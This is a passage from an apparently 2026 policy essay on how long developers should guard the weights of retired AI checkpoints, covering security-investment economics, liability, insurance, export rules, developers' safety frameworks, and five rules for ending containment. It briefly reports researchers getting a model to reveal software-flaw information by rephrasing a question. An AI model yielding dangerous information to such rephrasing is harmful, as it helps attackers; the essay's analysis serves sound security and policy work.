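A's marginal risk more than doubles and then drops to zero in a single month, so a half-life would describe it badly. If the group attacks 100 different companies each month, A accounts for 112 extra break-ins before a public model matches it, and the match undoes none of them. B accounts for the same 112 and for another 111 by the end of month 12, when it still adds more risk than it did on the day of the theft.

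The zeros for A hold only if the group's methods work equally well on the new model. If some worked only on the stolen copy and opened four more networks each month, A would still add four a month after the match.

The two columns are identical for the first seven months, and the open-weight model's average score in month 7 is the same whichever checkpoint the owner has lost. To find out which column applies, the owner has to run the new model and the stolen checkpoint against the same networks, with the same tools and computing budget.

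## Working out how much security a developer will pay for

Even if those tests show that a stolen copy of a checkpoint would still help criminals break into networks, the checkpoint's owner may decide that guarding it is not worth the money, because the owner pays for the security while the criminals' victims bear most of the harm. Economists have a standard model of how much a company should spend to protect information for its own benefit. Applying it to a checkpoint gives a rough estimate of how much security a developer will buy without outside pressure.

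### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company that already has some security and could buy more to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses these quantities:

- **λ** is the money the company loses if a breach happens.
- **t** is the probability that someone attempts one.
- **v** is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company buys no extra security.
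- **z** is what the company spends on extra security, which lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v).

With no extra spending, the expected loss is v × t × λ. The net benefit of spending z is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. In symbols, the best z satisfies

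−(∂S/∂z) × t × λ = 1

where ∂S/∂z is the change in the probability of success per extra dollar.

The best amount to spend depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where the constants α and β measure how much safety a dollar buys. For both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent, and it is often much lower. In the first family with β = 1, for example, it never exceeds 25 per cent.

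In the second family, if an attack is almost certain to succeed, extra security may do so little that the company should buy none. With a potential loss (t × λ) of $400,000 and α = 0.00001, the best spending is zero when v is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. A developer who believes that a determined state would get in anyway could use this reasoning to justify spending nothing more on defending against states.

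Maryland Smith (2026), the business school where the model originated, still presents 37 per cent as a practical benchmark and adds that companies can update the probabilities and losses as they learn more. A checkpoint's owner would have to update them often, because λ falls as the checkpoint loses commercial value.

### When the 37 per cent limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every function that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, but these departed from several of the original assumptions. Willemson's own function describes a threat that the company can remove completely by spending an amount b:

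S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero from b upwards

The company should then spend at most ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. With k just above 2, this maximum share is close to 50 per cent, and Willemson explains how to adjust the function to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Without one technical condition about smoothness, k can be as low as 1. The maximum share is 79 per cent at k = 1.1 and approaches 100 per cent as k approaches 1.

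The 37 per cent limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. To see why, let z be the best level of spending and r the fraction of the remaining risk that a dollar removes at that level. Earlier dollars removed at least that fraction, so spending z reduces the original probability v to at most v × e^(−rz). At the best level, r times the remaining expected loss equals 1. Multiplying both sides by z shows that z is at most rz × e^(−rz) times the original expected loss, and x × e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

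Security for model weights could easily break this condition. If a developer moves nine of ten copies of a file into a guarded facility, a thief can still steal the tenth, so spending on the last copy may reduce risk far more than spending on the first nine. A guarded facility also has a large fixed cost, which Gordon and Loeb's limit excludes.

Attackers may also respond to what the developer does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains. With such an attacker, it may be rational for a defender to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and the spending level calculated with the Gordon–Loeb model is too low for a broad range of systems.

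Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model. It assumes a risk-neutral company, which treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million. Few people would treat a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that way. The model is therefore more suitable for a checkpoint whose main danger is break-ins at companies than for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

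### A hypothetical security budget

The figures in this example are invented. On its release day, a checkpoint is worth $2 billion to its developer, and the value halves every six months, which is within the range that Anthropic's revenue suggests. Without extra security, the probability of theft is 5 per cent a year. A theft would destroy all the remaining commercial value and do $1 billion of harm to outsiders, such as the companies that the thief breaks into. The yearly ceiling on spending is then

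ceiling = 1/e × 5% × loss if stolen

| | At release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | $2 billion | $500 million | $125 million |
| Ceiling, developer's own loss only | $36.8 million | $9.2 million | $2.3 million |
| Ceiling, with constant outside harm | $55.2 million | $27.6 million | $20.7 million |
| Ratio of that ceiling to the developer's own | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
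| Ceiling, if outside harm halves every year | $55.2 million | $18.4 million | $6.9 million |
| Ratio of that ceiling to the developer's own | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The developer's own ceiling falls to one-sixteenth of its initial value over two years, because that period is four half-lives. The ceiling that includes outside harm falls much less, and it cannot fall below $18.4 million as long as that harm stays at $1 billion.

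The ratio equals 1 + outside harm ÷ commercial value. The probability of theft and the 37 per cent limit both cancel out, so an error in either would not change the ratio. Only the two half-lives determine whether it grows. If outside harm halves every year while commercial value halves every six months, the ratio keeps rising, but more slowly. If both halve every six months, it stays at 1.5. If someone publishes an open-weight model that makes the stolen copy redundant, outside harm falls to zero and the ratio falls to 1.

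The shortfall in dollars, which is the difference between the two ceilings, can stay constant or shrink even as the ratio rises. If outside harm is constant, the shortfall is $18.4 million at every age. If the harm halves every year, the shortfall falls from $18.4 million at release to $4.6 million after two years. The newest model may therefore have the largest shortfall, even though the oldest gets the smallest share of the protection it needs.

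These are ceilings, and the developer may want to spend much less. Suppose that the first $25 million a year would halve the probability of theft and $50 million would cut it to a third. This is Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, and the best yearly spending in millions of dollars is √(25 × expected loss) − 25, or zero if that is negative:

| Best yearly spending | At release | After one year | After two years |
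|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own loss only | $25 million | $0 | $0 |
| With constant outside harm | $36.2 million | $18.3 million | $12.5 million |
| If outside harm halves every year | $36.2 million | $10.4 million | $0 |

On these assumptions, a developer that considers only its own loss stops buying extra security for the checkpoint after a year. If harm to others stays constant, a developer that counts it would still spend $12.5 million after two years. But if that harm halves every year, even a developer that counts all of it should stop buying extra security by then, although its ceiling is three times that of a developer that considers only its own loss.

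The example probably overstates the developer's own incentive, because a quiet theft may leave most of the model's revenue untouched. If the theft cost the developer only a tenth of the checkpoint's value, the developer's ceiling at release would be $3.7 million and the ratio would already be 6. The table also uses the checkpoint's value on a single day. Its average value over the first year is about $1.08 billion, so the developer's ceiling for that year is about $20 million.

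The 5 per cent could change as well. Rivals may lose interest in an old model, which would lower both ceilings equally. Criminals who need only a good-enough model may prefer the old one if the developer has shifted its protection to newer files.

### Why developers might protect old models anyway

The calculation predicts that developers will under-protect old models, but it assumes that each checkpoint has its own defences and budget. Gordon and Loeb did not model a single investment that protects several sets of information. A developer that keeps all its weights on the same secure servers protects the old ones at almost no extra cost. If it released a $2 billion checkpoint every six months, with the same half-life, its checkpoints would together be worth nearly $4 billion. Those two years old or more would make up only a sixteenth of that value but would have the same protection as the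 rest.

This protection lasts only while the old files stay on those servers and the company has a valuable new model to guard. A developer that stops developing frontier models loses most of its own reason to pay for the servers. Sharing servers also means that one break-in can expose every checkpoint.

Old weights can also be cheaper to guard than new ones. While a model is on sale, the developer has to run it on many machines, often in other companies' data centres. Once the model is retired, hardly anyone needs access to its weights. Nevo calculates that cutting the number of people who can read them from 50 to five would raise the chance of avoiding an insider leak from 36 to 90 per cent.

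The developer can also lose more than sales of the old model. The weights might reveal training methods that the company still uses. If the theft led to a well-publicised attack, the company could lose customers for its newest products, and a court might order the company to compensate victims. The next table adds each of these losses to the example of the two-year-old checkpoint. The added amounts are invented, and outside harm stays at $1 billion.

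| What the developer would lose | Its total loss | Its yearly ceiling | Ratio with outside harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining commercial value only | $125 million | $2.3 million | 9 |
| Also secrets worth $100 million | $225 million | $4.1 million | 5.4 |
| Also $500 million of business through lost reputation | $625 million | $11.5 million | 2.6 |
| Also compensation for a quarter of outside harm | $375 million | $6.9 million | 3 |

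Each row adds one item to the first row. Damage to reputation could matter most, because it depends on the size of the company rather than the age of the model. But the developer's reputation suffers only if the public learns of the theft and connects it with the harm, so a spy agency that keeps its copy secret does not damage it. The value of any secrets in old weights is even less certain.

Safety commitments can tie security to how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does. A developer that keeps such a commitment does not reduce security merely because sales have fallen. However, developers write their own commitments and can usually change them.

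### What developers are known to do

There is too little public evidence to confirm that developers under-protect old models. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4, it did not announce any reduction in the model's protection, which is slight evidence against the prediction. The 2024 leak of Miqu slightly supports it, because Mistral's chief executive described Miqu as an old model. But Mistral had never guarded Miqu closely, so the leak is weak evidence about how companies treat files they once guarded closely.

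No leading developer appears to publish what it spends on protecting its weights, let alone how much it spends on each checkpoint. Outsiders also don't know whether retired weights stay on the same servers as current ones, or how many employees can still read them. A developer could answer most of these questions without helping a thief. For example, it could state that it does not raise the limit on how many people can access a model's weights when it retires the model, and let an outside auditor check.

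The largest companies can probably afford the extra spending. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the $18.4 million difference between the two ceilings in the example equals about five hours of revenue. Smaller developers may find it harder, particularly if their only valuable model has just lost its customers.

### Theft as a risk to investors

Anthropic treats theft as a business risk in its October 2026 filing to sell shares. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic also warned that people who copy or distil its models could reproduce their abilities without its safety controls, which might raise national security concerns.

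Anthropic has therefore told investors about a danger beyond lost sales. But a list of risks does not commit a company to any level of security, and lawyers have good reason to make the list long. Anthropic's runs to more than 90 pages, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mills also reports that Anthropic admits its success depends on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Guarding a retired checkpoint has to compete for money with building better models.

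Anthropic's legal form means its board could defend spending $20 million a year on securing a model that earns nothing. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the long-term benefit of humanity. An independent trust can also generally elect directors who will make up a majority of the board. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the board strikes this balance, so a hospital that criminals attacked with a stolen model could not use the duty to claim compensation.

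Disclosure rules also follow commercial loss to some extent. Listed American companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a company's best new model would almost certainly be material, but the theft of a retired model that could still help someone attack a power grid might not be, unless the company expected lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

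### Whether courts would make developers count outside harm

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls the harm that cyberattacks do to outsiders an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. It concludes that companies may rationally spend less on cybersecurity than is best for society. Courts can correct this by making careless companies pay for the harm.

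American courts have a test for negligence that closely resembles the Gordon–Loeb rule. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if he omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Unlike the Gordon–Loeb rule, Hand's test counts harm to other people.

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and lowers the probability of theft from 5 to 4 per cent. For the two-year-old checkpoint in the example, it saves the developer an expected $1.25 million (1 per cent of $125 million), so a developer considering only its own losses would not buy it. The expected saving rises to $11.25 million when harm to others is included. By Hand's test, a developer that declined to buy the precaution would be negligent.

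A victim would still have trouble winning, because courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued companies that made the fertiliser they believed the bombers had used. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, partly because it held that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the harm.

Another case suggests how a victim might win. In 1973, thieves in Alaska blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft, and the blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. In 1978, the state's supreme court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were liable, even though thieves had set off the explosion, and did not require proof that the companies had been careless. The court reasoned that storing explosives near homes was dangerous enough to justify this. A court could reason similarly about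 weights that help people build weapons, but no court is known to have done so. The situations also differ because the explosives went off where they were stored, while a thief would use stolen weights somewhere else and probably much later.

The victim would also have to prove that the stolen checkpoint made a difference. Investigators might never learn which model an attacker used. Even if they did, the developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with an open-weight model. This argument about marginal risk becomes stronger as public models improve. That is sensible if public models really have made the checkpoint redundant, but a court could wrongly conclude that they have because one of them has a similar benchmark score.

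Damages also cannot exceed what the developer is able to pay. A company with $5 billion in assets has little financial reason to distinguish between a $5 billion disaster and a $50 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

### Whether insurers would demand better security

Liability insurance could turn a distant risk of lawsuits into a yearly bill. If an insurer charged less for well-guarded weights, the developer would save money each year by guarding them. But liability insurance covers only what the developer might legally owe, so an insurer would have no reason to charge for harm to victims who could not win in court.

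Insurance might also make developers less careful, since someone else pays for part of the loss. LawAI, a research institute, accepts this danger but argues that insurers can often still reduce harm when companies had too little reason to be careful even without insurance. It gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner gets no benefit from protecting them, but an insurer that covers the whole street would. The equivalent for stolen weights would be an insurer that covers both the developer and many of the businesses a thief might attack.

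Such an insurer would need enough money to cover a very large loss. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Accounts of the amount differ, but it may be as much as $300 million. Even the highest figure would cover less than a third of the outside harm in the example. For comparison, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a settlement. In its filing a year later, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

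Some insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance with a shared industry fund for nuclear accidents. The paper also proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against common standards. The two proposals would work better together, because a backstop would help victims, but if every developer paid the same for it, better security would not reduce a developer's payments. With independent checks, the fund could charge careless companies more.

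### Why trade-secret law follows the market price

Model weights can be trade secrets, and American law lets the owner of a trade secret sue someone who steals it. To qualify, the weights must have economic value because others do not know them, and the owner must take reasonable measures to keep them secret. This secrecy requirement gives a developer a reason to guard its weights, but only while it wants to keep the right to sue. The weights of a retired model with no remaining economic value might not qualify.

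Remedies often depend on the thief's head start, which is how much sooner it got the technology than it could have developed it lawfully. Suppose the thief would have needed six months to build an equally good model. In the example, half of a checkpoint's future profit comes in the next six months. If the theft eliminated that profit, the owner's claim would be worth $1 billion on release day but $62.5 million two years later. The harm to outsiders could be $1 billion on both dates.

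Courts sometimes make a thief pay the development costs it avoided, which could be very large for a frontier model, but they disagree on when to do so. In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a $140 million award for avoided costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), another threw out an award of about $285 million, partly because the secrets had kept their value to their owner.

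Even a large court award would go to the developer, not to the people harmed. A company that uses stolen weights to compete in the American market might have assets that a court can seize. A foreign intelligence service or an anonymous criminal group probably would not, and these thieves are the most likely to want an old model for the harm it can still do.

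## Deciding how long a checkpoint must be contained

The law and the market give a developer little reason to guard a checkpoint that no longer earns money, so the developer or a regulator has to decide deliberately when protection may end. There are five main candidates for a rule:

- **Commercial value:** protect the checkpoint until it is worth almost nothing to its owner.
- **Fixed term:** protect it for a number of years chosen in advance.
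- **Public equivalent:** protect it until an open-weight model matches it in the dangerous ability.
- **Named defences:** protect it until particular defences are working.
- **Deletion:** protect it until someone has verified that no copy is left.

Developers can use the same rules to decide when to relax protection, for example from a level meant to stop foreign states to one meant to stop criminals.

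### When the model stops earning money

The commercial-value rule is the easiest to apply because a developer already knows what each model earns. It also means the developer never has to pay to guard a model that earns nothing. The rule fails if an outdated product is still good enough to do harm, as happened with machines for enriching uranium.

In the early 1970s Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company, was developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked from 1972 for a Dutch firm that helped design them. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days translating secret papers on a newer German machine, and at the end of 1975 he went home with what he had learned. Pakistan used this knowledge to build two types of centrifuge: the P-1, based on a Dutch design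 with an aluminium rotor, and the P-2, based on the German design with a steel rotor.

Urenco was already moving away from the Dutch aluminium machine while Khan was there. By the 1980s it was running much longer machines, and two later generations followed. Urenco keeps its designs secret, so the outputs below are outsiders' rough estimates. They are given in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about enough for one simple bomb, takes roughly 5,000 units.

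| Machine | Output per year | Machines needed for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 (Dutch design, early 1970s) | 2.5 units | 2,000 |
| P-2 (German design, 1970s) | 5 units | 1,000 |
| Urenco's TC-12 (1990s) | 40 units | 125 |
| Urenco's TC-21 (2000s) | 100 units | 50 |

Nobody could sell enrichment at a profit with a centrifuge that does a fortieth of the work of a competitor's, but a government that wants a bomb can build more centrifuges. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Iran bought P-1 drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987, announced its first enriched uranium from a set of P-1s in 2006, and still had thousands of them installed when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Libya received 20 complete P-1s in 1997 and gave up its programme in 2003. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists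 a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, which one of the scientists thought were probably based on the P-2.

If Urenco had followed the commercial-value rule, it could have stopped guarding the aluminium design by about 1980, seven years before Iran bought it and 45 years before the bombing. Obsolescence even helped the design spread, because Pakistan's move to the P-2 in the 1980s left Khan's network with P-1s to sell. A state that has stolen an AI model might likewise be more willing to pass it on once it has a better one.

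The comparison is limited because Khan took the designs while they were current and Urenco was still trying to protect them. The case shows how long an old design can stay dangerous, but not that anyone relaxed protection too early. Another limit is that people remember the case because it went badly.

Stolen model weights differ from stolen centrifuge drawings in three important ways. A thief with enough chips can run the weights at once, whereas Pakistan needed years, special steel and a network of foreign suppliers to make its drawings work. The other two differences can shorten the risk from weights. Another developer may publish an equally good model for anyone to download, and patches can block some of the attacks a model makes possible, but neither has an equivalent for centrifuges and nuclear bombs. A checkpoint's marginal risk can therefore end decades sooner than that of the P-1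 centrifuge.

Governments can also control uranium more easily than files. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took enormous effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but was somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. AI's closest equivalent is the supply of chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

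### After a fixed term

With a fixed term, the release date is enough to determine when containment ends. The developer can budget for the term, an auditor can check it, and nobody can use poor sales as a reason to end it early. But someone has to set its length before knowing how fast defences or public models will improve. If the term is five years, that could be four years longer than necessary for a model that finds software flaws, and several years too short for one that helps people make viruses.

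American rules on government secrets deal with this problem by combining time limits with exceptions for dangerous information. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, an official who classifies a document normally sets a date or event for its release, no more than 25 years away. Historically valuable records become public automatically at 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, for example because the information would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. At 50 years, except in extraordinary cases, agencies can keep secret only the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of such weapons. Keeping anything secret beyond 75 years requires permission from a panel of several agencies.

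The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets no time limit on the secrecy of nuclear weapon designs. They stay secret until the government decides that publishing them would not create an undue risk to national security.

After 25 years, an ordinary secret becomes public unless an agency justifies keeping it, while a bomb design stays secret unless someone justifies releasing it. The second default is safer for a checkpoint, because a developer that forgets to review an old file will go on guarding it. A fixed term could work if it set a date on which the developer must run its tests again, with protection continuing unless the results support ending it.

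The danger-based default has a drawback too. Officials rarely get into trouble for keeping something secret too long, so they can keep harmless material secret for decades. A developer's security staff would have the same incentive, and a growing stock of old files could distract them from the few that matter.

### When a public equivalent exists

The public-equivalent rule ends containment once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, because guarding the old checkpoint then prevents almost no additional harm. Unlike a fixed term, the rule adjusts to events, but "equivalent" is hard to define.

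The US government wrote a version of this rule into law in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The framework required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted all published weights. Customers abroad could still use a model over the internet.

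The Bureau imposed the control because it considered theft permanent. A terrorist organisation that got hold of an advanced model's weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities", and after one diversion it would be difficult to stop copies from spreading. But the Bureau exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. It argued that anyone who wanted to misuse AI could use the open-weight model and would have "no incentive" to divert a weaker closed one.

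The detailed wording was less simple. It exempted a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", as the most advanced published model. In effect, the threshold was

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best open-weight model

Suppose matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer could then have stored a closed model abroad without a licence if training it had taken 2 × 10^26. This test has two problems. An average score can hide a large gap in biology, so a dangerous closed model could lose its protection. The number of operations also depends on the training method. The Bureau noted that secret improvements let closed developers get more ability from the same computing power. If the methods of open-weight developers set the threshold, a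 closed model could fall below it and still be more capable than the best open-weight model.

An exporter could classify its own model or ask the Bureau to do so, and the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could issue technical opinions. The Bureau specified who would judge equivalence, which most proposals don't do. But when the rule came out, no open-weight model was known to have used more than 10^26 operations, so the moving part of the threshold had not yet had any effect.

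Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the new administration told its officials not to enforce it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration objected that the rule's requirements were burdensome and that it damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Neither objection applies to the idea of ending control when a public equivalent exists.

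GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although the department was acting as if it no longer applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change also removed the export classification for model weights. The US government has therefore written a public-equivalent rule but never tested one in practice.

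American secrecy law takes the opposite approach. Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure of the same or similar information does not automatically declassify a document, and an official still has to review it and decide whether to declassify it. This protects against careless claims that two pieces of information are equivalent, but it sometimes keeps information classified when it is already widely known.

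### When a rival's model counts as an equivalent

A similar argument arose in June 2026 over models that Anthropic was selling. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline. According to media reports, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without the rephrasing.

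Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed the controls after about two weeks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions, and that Anthropic had first been allowed to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber-defence partners. The order of events suggests that conditions and trusted users mattered, but it doesn't show how much weight officials gave to the comparison with GPT-5.5.

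GPT-5.5 was a closed model that criminals could use only under OpenAI's monitoring, so it was not a public equivalent. Anthropic's argument was reasonable in a dispute about customers' access, but it would be a much weaker reason to stop guarding weights.

Several developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise safeguards for dangerous models, blur the same distinction. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

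Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which said that Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also says that whether the company adopts some protections may depend on whether other developers do.

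The best defence of these clauses is that a company that spends heavily on safeguards while its rivals spend nothing may lose customers to them without making anyone safer. That defence works for weights only if thieves can get a rival's model as easily as the company's own. A rival that sells a closed model with weak filters has not given anyone its weights. If the rival also guards its weights badly, thieves may prefer to steal those, but a second stolen model can still add to the harm when the two are good at different things.

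One developer's use of such a clause can also trigger another's. Suppose one developer protects its weights at level 4 on some scale and a rival releases a comparable model protected at level 2. The first developer drops to level 3, just above its rival. A third developer, also at level 4, now has two competitors with weaker protection and drops as well. Both developers that lowered their protection followed their own frameworks, but the industry is less secure.

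*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns of this kind of collective weakening. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a definition, an outsider can hardly judge whether a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a developer that uses an exception written into the framework has arguably not violated it.

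To apply the public-equivalent rule properly, the owner needs to test the dangerous skill directly rather than rely on average scores. The open-weight model also has to be downloadable already, since a promised release may never come.

### When named defences are in place

Under the named-defences rule, containment ends when the world can cope with the checkpoint's dangerous ability. For a cyber checkpoint, the condition might be that nearly all important machines have patches for nearly all the flaws it can exploit. For a biological checkpoint, it might be that almost every DNA seller blocks test orders for dangerous sequences and that vaccine stocks are ready.

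Containment can be a way to buy time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes between following the most advanced models at any moment, which always need enormous resources, and restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Restricting a fixed ability gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

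Toner therefore opposes trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading indefinitely, but she favours delaying them. The buffer can also grow if evaluators recognise a coming ability sooner:

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date someone clearly foresees it

If in March evaluators foresee an ability that open-weight models will have the following January, defenders have ten months to prepare. Foreseeing it two months earlier and delaying its spread by four months would give them 16. Guarding weights helps delay the spread, and it is far less intrusive than the surveillance Toner worries about because it restricts only the people who hold one particular file. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies also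 need to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

But people may waste the time. Toner's suggestions for using it include training operators of critical infrastructure, improving disease monitoring and screening DNA orders more strictly. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI's ability to help novices create known pathogens. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the federal screening framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a replacement.

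The same period of containment achieves less if defenders start work late. Suppose defenders remove 8 per cent of the remaining weaknesses in each month they work, and a public equivalent arrives after a year. If they start at once, 37 per cent of the original weaknesses will still be there for attackers when it arrives (0.92^12). If they start after nine months, 78 per cent will be (0.92^3).

Delaying an attack by a year is worth something even if defenders waste the time, because that year passes without the attack. The objection is therefore a reason to do more with the time, but only a weak reason to guard weights less. It is also a reason not to set a fixed term on the assumption that defenders will be ready when it ends. The named-defences rule avoids that assumption, since the weights stay protected until the work on those defences is finished.

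Containment can also go on forever, because the owner of a checkpoint cannot make hospitals replace old equipment or governments fund vaccine stocks. If the condition for ending containment covers every machine in the world, nobody will meet it. If it covers too few, the owner may end containment while an important target is still exposed. Governments might also feel less urgency if they know the owner has to keep the checkpoint contained until they act.

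Toner also warns that better elicitation could suddenly make existing models much more capable hackers, so the evidence for this rule must come from recent tests in which skilled people use the checkpoint to attack the defences. A defence can also lapse after containment ends, when the owner can no longer take the file back.

### Only when the file is gone

The deletion rule requires full protection for as long as any copy exists. The argument for it is that every other rule relies on a judgement that could be wrong, and such a mistake could not be undone.

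To apply the rule, the owner needs a complete list of every place that has held a copy, including backups, test machines and partners' data centres. The owner also needs an outside auditor who can check each place. The auditor can confirm that known copies are gone but can't prove there were never any others. An employee's secret copy, or one a spy took years earlier, would survive even the most careful deletion.

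The rule can also be wasteful. A developer that applied it strictly would have to keep guarding a harmless old model as if it were dangerous, or destroy it to save money. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keeping its old models' weights, so under this rule it would have to guard them indefinitely, even after anyone could download a better model.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists models that can run only on specific hardware as a technical alternative. A thief who copied the file would also need the right machines. The paper rates the idea's technological readiness as low, meaning that it lacks even a working prototype or a full definition, so it is no reason to relax protection today.

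### Two checkpoints under all five rules

Suppose a developer releases two checkpoints on 1 January 2027. One is dangerous mainly because it can break into computer networks, and the other mainly because it can help people make biological viruses. Each is worth $2 billion at release, loses half its value every six months and leaves the market in July 2028.

In October 2027 an open-weight model matches both checkpoints on average benchmark scores. In direct tests, it is as good as the first at hacking but far worse than the second at biology. Developers of open-weight models filter their training data, and none of them releases a model that matches the second checkpoint in the period covered.

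| Rule | Condition for ending protection | Cyber checkpoint | Biology checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Worth less than $100 million | March 2029 | March 2029 |
| Fixed term | Five years after release | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| Public equivalent | An open-weight model matches it in direct tests of the dangerous skill | October 2027 | No date |
| Named defences | Cyber: 95 per cent of important systems are safe from it. Biology: screening, detection and vaccine stocks work in tests | June 2030 | January 2035 |
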